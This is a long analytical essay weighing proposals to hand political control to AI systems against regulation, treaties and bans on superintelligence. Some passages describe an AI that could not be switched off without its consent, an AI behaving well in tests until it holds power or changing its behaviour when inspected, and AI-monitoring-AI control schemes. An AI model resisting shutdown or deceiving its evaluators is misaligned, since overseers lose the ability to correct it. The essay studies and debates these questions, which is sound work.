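Elected officials would still make the laws, and the AIs would decide only which orders a democracy may give. Alexander compares this to the trust that countries already place in their soldiers, but admits that it is more final. A later government could not easily reverse it, because the AIs are there to refuse any order to make them obey the president. The proposal's name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. The precedent is awkward because the officers decided for themselves when the republic was in danger. Military AIs would have to make the same kind of judgement whenever two candidates both claimed to have won an election.

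"President Claude" deals with a problem that honest soldiers would not solve. Corrupt politicians might still win elections with propaganda written by superhuman AI, then divide the future among their friends. The smallest remedy Alexander can think of is a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. He imagines a 2028 ballot with JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. This Claude cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults people wiser than itself, and agrees with the voter more than the other four candidates do. Alexander asks what could be wrong with voting for it.

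The AI would have a president's powers, and people would keep their votes, their legislature and their courts. They could legally reverse the arrangement at the next election, but an AI that could out-argue everyone might never lose one. If the soldiers were also AIs, people would have to rely on them to remove the AI president.

In the "Parliament of Angels", every citizen has an AI representative. People could train theirs by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and the few points on which they disagree. The AI would vote as its owner would if they had more intelligence, better information and thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's AIs. Alexander wants to avoid the faults of both elected representatives, who may be corrupt or out of touch, and referendums, whose voters have no time to read the small print. His invented example is a Californian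 ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act, which gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the interest group behind it.

The AI representatives would decide most legislation, but citizens could overrule their own representative on any issue and vote directly. Alexander ranks this as a stronger handover than President Claude, though it arguably leaves people with more control, since each of them can take back their vote. A lot would depend on who makes the representatives. If most of them ran on one company's model, a slight bias in that model would tilt most of the votes the same way, and few citizens would read enough bills to notice.

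The fourth arrangement is "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI with that job would decide when to use force, and people would make all other political decisions. Its duties would be narrower than a president's, but it would have to be stronger than any army or rival AI, so nobody could switch it off without its consent. Otherwise it couldn't protect people from whoever had the power to switch it off.

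The fifth is "God". Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She tentatively thinks he favours this version. People could ask the AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, and it would choose which decisions to make itself. They would keep whatever it thought good for them, which might be a great deal and even include elections, but they could recover their authority only if the AI agreed to return it.

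### A handover with a timetable

Teslo found that few people could tell her what a handover would look like in practice, and she considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, says in its announcement that *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. According to a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the announcement, the world's governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and a Citizen's Dividend helps make the average person about 200 times richer over the 2030s.

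Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a sceptical essay, reports that "mutual assured compute destruction" holds the agreement together. The phrase suggests nuclear deterrence with data centres as the targets. In this account, the story ends with people having "gods as servants" and setting out for nearby galaxies. Teslo describes the same scenario as a handover. If Alexander is right that a ruler can be a servant, both descriptions could be correct, and what matters is whether people could still dismiss the AI systems.

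A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement criticises the plan for neglecting politics. The commenter assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they cannot separate from their rivalry with China, and objects that the plan omits the possibility of Washington taking over the AI companies. These are reasons to doubt that the delay will happen, but they don't show that it would be a mistake.

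### Why an AI might make the best arbiter

Decentralised control is difficult because any enforcer strong enough to restrain everyone is also strong enough to dominate them. Handoverists propose an enforcer that has no wish to dominate. People have never had this option, because nobody could design a ruler's character or inspect it before he took power. If alignment worked, people could do both with an AI system. Two hostile states could also examine the same system before accepting it as a referee, which they cannot do with each other's generals.

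Competition strengthens the case for handing over control. Suppose two countries would both prefer to keep people in charge of their armies, but machines make better decisions in a thousandth of the time. Each has to fear that the other will let the machines decide. A treaty would help only if both could detect cheating, which is difficult when cheating only takes a change of software. Companies face similar pressure from their rivals. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon says handover is easy to oppose in principle, but he thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever they were founded to do. If he is right, people who refuse to choose a handover may still get a worse one, to whichever systems win the competition. An AI that shares human values could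 act as an arbiter, ending the race and preventing both war and tyranny.

Alexander adds that at a high enough level of technology a dictator could rule forever, so a would-be dictator has to win only once to end freedom permanently. If the chance of a permanent tyranny is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% over a century and about 0.004% over a thousand years. Handing control to an AI concentrates the risk in a single decision. Even if the AI had a 50% chance of turning out badly, the handover would look safer than human rule over any period longer than 69 years.

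This calculation assumes that people never learn to make tyranny less likely, and that an AI that starts out good stays good in every later version. It also compares handing over control now with never doing so. If the risk of tyranny is 1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of remaining free to about 90%. If research in those years cut the risk of a bad AI from 50% to 20%, the chance of success would be 0.90 × 0.80, or about 72%, compared with 50% for an immediate handover. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research raises the chance of a good AI by more than about 1% of its current value. So someone who accepts Alexander's fear of permanent tyranny still has reason to want a delay like the one in *AI 2040*.

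### Checking a ruler before appointing it

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. Alexander asks voters in his election to assume that the candidate is, and he complains that people resist by insisting it must have some hidden flaw. He says machines can do better than people and cites a woodworking machine that cuts right angles to within a fraction of a millimetre. But a carpenter can check a right angle with a set square, and nobody has a comparable instrument for checking benevolence.

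Testing would help, but only to a limited extent. If an AI behaved well in 10,000 independent tests, we could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, an AI ruler that made a million important decisions could still get 300 of them badly wrong. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the job, which they can't fully do because no test can actually put the AI in permanent charge of the world. An AI that wanted power for itself would have a strong reason to behave well until it had that power.

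Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks current methods are far from good enough. TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice" when development starts to go wrong. It also reports his estimate of a 50% chance of disaster if the laboratories proceed as fast as they can. People could use AI to check AI, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that they may be unable to trust the results.

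How much certainty people need depends on what they are handing over. A flawed representative in the Parliament of Angels might cast some bad votes before its owner noticed and replaced it, whereas nobody would be able to replace a flawed God.

People could try to make a handover reversible by building an AI that steps down when asked, but they would have to decide who may ask. If the president can, a tyrant who becomes president can remove the AI. If a majority of voters can, a demagogue with superhuman propaganda might win them over, which is the danger that led Alexander to propose an AI president. Bad people could use any override that can remove a bad AI to remove a good one. Handoverists can reduce this risk by requiring a large majority or a long waiting period, but either safeguard also makes a real mistake harder to correct.

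### A population that no longer governs itself

Teslo would still have doubts about a handover even if there were a perfect test of alignment. She writes that people would be kept in comfort in a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. She also hasn't found a good answer to how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

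Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as a vision to aim for, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. People in the Culture live long, free and pleasant lives, and artificial Minds make the major decisions, including what the society values. Obsolete, which is hostile to the AI industry, concedes that letting people stay in charge alongside such Minds might come to feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. But it distinguishes sharply between individuals choosing to delegate particular decisions and a few technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently.

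Alexander could answer that hardly anyone governs now. One vote among 150 million almost never decides an election, and he thinks bad politicians have cost lives, kept people poor and taken away freedoms. This is a serious answer, because having a vote does little to make up for deaths caused by bad government. But Teslo is talking about what people can do together, and under an AI God voters would lose their collective power to remove a government.

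Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a world record within days. The record is real, but the friend missed most of what speedrunners enjoy. Self-government may also be worth doing partly for its own sake, in which case people would lose something in a handover even if every decision improved. This loss is greatest under God. Kemalist AI largely avoids it, because people would go on arguing, legislating and holding elections, and would give up only the ability to abolish these activities by force.

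### The row over Anthropic

In November 2026 the heads of rival AI companies began to speak publicly against handing control to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier that month that it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" in return for a cure for cancer. Some observers took such comments as a jab at Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei.

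Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a handover in a post on 22 November. But in another part of the post, which Nash quotes in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*, Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

Three days later the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to its unnamed sources, many people there believed humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a copy of Axios's follow-up story, mentions a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

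"Some decision-making power" could range from letting an AI steer a car to letting it run the world. The slide is more specific. Obsolete quotes it as a question about Anthropic's vision for a better world in 5, 10 and 15 years, with the phrase about a god in a box in brackets, and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. It may have been a joke or a note for discussion, so it is weak evidence of a plan, but it does show that somebody senior at Anthropic was thinking in these terms.

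Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have said for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but argues that even a more efficient ruler would lack legitimacy, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. This contradicts Alexander, who would ask only whether the AI governed better.

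Amodei also accused his critics of confusing governing with automating particular tasks. He often favours letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a program from start to finish, because this will save lives. But he saw reasons to limit even this kind of automation, because AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control, fast automation could destroy jobs before workers had time to adapt, and people might prefer to do some things themselves. He did not want any single decision-maker to settle these questions. He said other executives repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

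His earlier remarks don't all fit this distinction neatly. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn things over to AI, which still concerns particular tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. That sounds closer to government, though he was making a prediction rather than a recommendation. Axios also reports him saying that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

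The distinction no longer holds when the task is building AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Writing code is a task, but a system that builds its successors also influences their values, and those successors may end up with far more power than any official. Amodei said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say where the limit should be.

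Obsolete challenges Amodei's claim to be a democrat. A democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build the technology, and Amodei has gone ahead without asking. When a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then backed away from that and suggested some kind of joint oversight, which would take years to arrange. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so the oversight might come too late. He did say he feared that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, which is a good reason not to hand it to Washington alone.

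On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*. The Random Archivist's *We Did Warn You*, a satire on both companies, summarises it as a proposal that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Amodei published his own proposals for regulation the same day.

Williams (2026) replied to Amodei on 5 December in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. He says that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also thinks the view is mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence at the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, instead found Amodei's public statements consistent. The closest thing to an exception he found was the old slide, which he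 dates to 2023 and does not attribute to Amodei.

Axios had reported what many employees believe, and Amodei denied believing it himself, so both may have told the truth. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has also disavowed what the policy writer Dean Ball calls a "silent consensus" for handover. The beliefs of Anthropic's staff matter whatever its chief executive thinks, because the staff train the systems that would govern.

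### Whether the laboratories have another plan

Mowshowitz opposes handover but is not much reassured when executives say they do too. In TheZvi's *AI #196*, published the day after Amodei's statement, he disputed the charge that Anthropic plans a handover, replying that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies know that the public does not want a handover and have nothing better to offer. They talk about democracy and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work something out later. In TheZvi's *AI #197*, he added that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative to handover looks even worse in one way or another.

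The most developed alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to remain more capable than misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that on the current path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. It could work only if AI progressed more slowly, and by Mowshowitz's account Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit on its pace.

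*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic does have a plan, which it infers from the company's behaviour. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over rivals to do alignment research. It would then build superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that puts the world permanently out of danger. The essay lists points in the strategy's favour, including that very few other plans for lasting safety exist in any detail. But it expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave almost no time for the research. A pivotal act also doesn't have to hand control to the AI. Whoever gave the AI its orders could keep control afterwards, which would be the concentration of power that Alexander proposed handover to avoid.

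Mowshowitz sets a demanding standard when he asks for a stable alternative. No constitution has been permanently stable, and people have lived under imperfect ones by repairing them. He could reply that repairs take time, and that a superintelligence controlled by the wrong people, or by nobody, might not allow any. An arrangement between people would then have to last only until alignment was much better understood. Apollo Research, a London research group, wants governments to start by finding out how far the handover of control to AI has already gone. It proposes that companies report how much of their AI development they have automated, since control could pass to machines through many small decisions that nobody recognised as a handover.

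Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad. He thinks it is close to insane to keep trying to build it when nobody has a good plan even for an aligned one. Teslo says some people she met in San Francisco would like an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own.

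## Keeping control with people through public institutions

Many critics of the AI industry, and lately some of its leaders, think that any outside force with the power to stop the industry should be a public institution. It could be a regulator, a group of governments or a treaty body, as long as it answers to people who do not own AI companies. Supporters disagree about whether the institution should supervise the building of superintelligence or forbid it, but they all want people to keep collective control of AI.

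### Boards and founders

On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. Fortune (2025) reports that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

The article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (October 2026) describes how Amodei's company, Anthropic, divided power when it filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* adds that the trust can remove directors and Amodei himself. On almost every other question, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through one special share, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of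 their equity, but the special share keeps its 50.1% however little stock they own. They lose that vote only after the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

These rules restrain the founders, who cannot pick most of the directors. They also protect the company from investors who might want it to cut corners on safety. But the trust's powers can be amended, and neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the public. If Anthropic builds a superintelligence, a handful of trustees, directors and founders will have decided to build it.

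A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had decided to keep this arrangement after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. So elected officials had some influence over who controls an AI company, but it came from their role overseeing charities, not from any law about AI.

### What Washington can do

The American government has more power over these companies than its AI laws give it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the military wanted. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Amodei gave his side hours later in CBS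 News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle.

In June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). Anthropic complied by switching both off for all its customers. Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter from security experts and argued that Mythos was good at finding software flaws, but not uniquely so. The order showed that officials could use export controls to take a leading model off the market.

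The government's ordinary reviews of frontier models, the most capable current models, are not very open either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework that officials use in these reviews.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short pact, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the problems are fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026)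 notes that it has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A company may therefore be able to choose its own auditor, which is the only one of the four layers outside the company.

According to Just Security, California and New York are the only American jurisdictions that impose enforceable duties on frontier developers. Their laws require companies to disclose what their models can do, but don't let regulators block a model's release. The federal government has strong powers but few public rules for using them.

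### Oversight by several governments

Amodei suggested to CBS in September 2026 that a combination of democratically elected governments could jointly oversee AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, sets out steps toward this.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks, and to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult. The democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

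He gives no voting rule for the governments. Requiring every government to approve each new model would offer the best protection against abuse, but it would let a single government hold up a useful system to win concessions on something else.

An objection from the French or Japanese government would bind an American company only if the US government enforced it, or if other governments could withhold something the company needed. Some of them could. Just Security calls the supply of advanced chips the most promising means of control, because only a few firms make the chips or the machines that produce them. Of the firms it names, TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch and Samsung is South Korean. Governments outside America could therefore have a real share of control if they were willing to restrict supplies to an ally.

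Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. This is a strong objection to voluntary agreements between companies, since the leader benefits if everyone slows down together. It has less force against government oversight, which could slow the leader most. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would rather not leave the pace to governments either, and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and states. The assembly would have no police or chip factories of its own, so it would need governments to carry out its decisions.

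### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Handoverists have to answer an argument in Altman and Greg Brockman's essay of 30 November 2026. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as writing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They conclude that alignment is not enough, and that there should also be a limit on how far AI exceeds people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

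The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. As do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports, he wanted developers to promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If *p*₁ to *p*_N are the probabilities it gave to the *N* pieces that really came next, then

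perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A more basic problem is that perplexity ranks models against one another, while Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, and language models overtook people at predicting text years ago. A perplexity score therefore cannot show whether a model is slightly or vastly beyond human understanding, so somebody would have to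 choose the limit on other grounds.

Under this plan, the laboratories would make that choice by agreement. According to Diario TI, the essay does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or any penalty for breaking the rules. Altman says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but the essay gives governments no specific role in that decision. It does explain why a common limit would help. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September for safety work and lost ground to competitors, and a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too.

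### Bills in Congress

A law could supply the verifier and the penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises an outline for a law that Amodei published on the same day as OpenAI's essay.

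| Proposal | Who decides | Over what | How officials would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce regulator, with private assessors it licenses | Companies' own plans and practices, with no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, suspending development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator | The release of each advanced model | No release without approval |
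| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models, and how fast capabilities may grow | Blocking models, and making developers liable for unintended acts against third parties |
| Amodei's outline | Public agencies or licensed testers | Training, internal use and release, and the use of new models to build their successors | Blocking any of these, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days |

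The waiting period would apply when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. During that time, the company could use the model for safety work but not to develop the next frontier model. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for makers of aircraft and medicines, because a single company that broke them could endanger everyone.

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a bill that Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because officials would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The outline of 30 November is much stricter than the bill, so either Amodei changed his mind or Anthropic asks for less in private than its chief executive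 does in public.

The FRONTIER Act has changed too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the July version would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. According to do Rosario, the Democrats' large victories in the November midterm elections could renew efforts to pass AI safety rules, but Trump opposes broad restrictions, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

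Timing is a problem for all these bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In September Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, the strictest parts of the draft would come into force after the danger they are meant to prevent.

### One shared project

Governments could also build advanced AI together instead of regulating the companies that build it. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report from 2023, describes a note in which OpenAI co-founders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested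 a similar government-led project as one way to coordinate the leading developers. They also wanted an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

In a shared project, the council would exercise joint control as an owner. Its own staff would do the work, so it would not have to find out what a private company was doing. No member could run the system alone, and the members could share the benefits under a rule they agreed on beforehand.

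Joint control is harder to achieve for AI than for particle physics. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, while an AI project would have to keep its models secret, since anyone with a copy could run one. No army needs a particle collider, so CERN's members have no reason to build their own in secret. A shared AI project would give its members joint control only if they also stopped companies and ministries from building rival systems. If they did, the project's council would run the most powerful machine in the world with no competitor to restrain it, and how it was used would depend largely on the council's voting rule and on who was left out.

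### Building no superintelligence yet

Other people want governments to agree to ban the building of superintelligence for now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

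PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until their builders can make them safe and people can keep them under democratic control. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Common Dreams reports that it would also create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

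The ban's scope depends on how the law defines superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" as well as those that could dominate humans. Matching people is a much lower threshold than the one in Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding them in nearly everything. Today's models already match experts in some fields, so a court might have to decide how many fields are enough.

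A ban is a way of controlling AI development, though people sometimes speak of it as giving up on control. At present, any capable developer can decide for everyone by going ahead. Under a treaty, the parties would have to agree before anyone could build. If five powers signed and lifting the ban took four votes, any two of them could keep it in place. The parties would therefore have joint control, even with no machine to operate while the ban lasted. Congress could repeal even Sanders's permanent ban.

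Part of the case for waiting is that institutions could enforce a ban on superintelligence more easily than they could supervise a superintelligence. Supervising one would require officials to judge the conduct of something much cleverer than they are, whereas enforcing a ban mainly requires them to notice that somebody is building one, which still takes very large numbers of chips. A ban is also easier to reverse than a superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* covers nothing weaker, so people could go on using AI to design medicines or check software in the meantime.

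Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Casar answered the same night that people must ban AI too powerful for them to control. Amodei partly agrees, since he would let regulators forbid the training of an unsafe model. They disagree about what should happen when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Amodei's outline would let a company carry on unless a regulator finds the risk unacceptable, while the *Statement on Superintelligence* would let nobody start until scientists broadly agree that the risk is under control. In TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects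 that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example of responsible conduct, which leads others to race as well.

### Supervisors who do not understand

Every plan for supervision needs officials who can tell whether an AI system is safe. Defenders of supervision can point out that people already oversee things they don't fully understand. A judge who doesn't know how to do surgery can still hear evidence about a botched operation, and an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft until its maker proves that the wings will hold. An institution can likewise require the builder of an AI system to prove that it is safe, and refuse approval if the evidence is weak.

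This works when independent experts understand the product well enough to test the builder's evidence, and when the product behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI system, unlike a wing, might change its behavior to pass. As AI improves, fewer people will also be able to follow its reasoning. Altman and Brockman's limit is an attempt to stop before too few can, so it answers the objection better than inspection alone does, but it leaves open how anyone would know that point was near.

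Officials also need to act on what they understand. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for evaluators who work inside companies. Federal Reserve supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank long before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. Evaluators inside an AI company could likewise see a danger and be unable to stop it, unless they report to someone who can.

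### Enforcers who abuse their power

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Verdon makes a similar complaint about having to police every basement. An authority that could see into every computer would itself be dangerous, especially if its officials had AI to help them read what they found.

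For now, enforcement need not go that far. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories and large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, but could leave laptops alone. This reply gets weaker as hardware and training methods improve. Once dangerous AI no longer needs industrial hardware, a ban would, like Buterin's pause, either lapse or become much more intrusive. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to treat it as a way to gain time.

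The harder problem is that the state, which would be asked to guard against the dangers of AI, is also likely to abuse it. Anthropic refused to help the government with domestic mass surveillance, and the same government would license Anthropic's models under the MONITOR Act. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman describes two dangers: losing control of the future to AI, and concentrating extraordinary power in too few hands. A regulator strong enough to keep AI under control could itself hold too much power.

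Separating the power to stop a system from the power to use it, as Buterin's pause does, would reduce this risk. A regulator that can only block models might cause delay and unfairness, but it cannot use a blocked model to run a surveillance programme. Published rules and a right of appeal would help with the unfairness, and Anthropic had little of either when it received the Commerce Department's order in June. But these protections take time. The court hearing in Anthropic's draft bill would have protected companies against an arbitrary government, but it might also have let a dangerous model run during the proceedings.

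### Rivals who defect

The most common objection is that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. In February 2026 an American delegation told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July the UN Secretary-General called in Geneva for global governance of AI, according to Brookings (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

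Suppose a state that has signed a ban would gain *G* by secretly building a superintelligence and lose *L* if other states caught it in time. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, the state gains on average by cheating when (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*, so inspection deters cheating only if *q* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors must catch more than 90% of cheats. If leaders believe the winner takes everything, *G* is so large that almost no inspection system could deter them.

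But *G* is large only if the winner can control what it builds. If a leader thinks losing control would be as bad as victory would be good, building in secret stops being attractive once the chance of keeping control falls below one half, even if nobody is watching. Rivals who are convinced of the danger therefore need much less policing than rivals who expect to gain, so agreement among scientists about the danger could support a treaty as much as inspectors do.

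Xi's refusal is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China might reject terms that keep it behind but still accept a pause that binds both sides equally. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate such a pause. The United States has not offered one, so nobody knows how China would respond.

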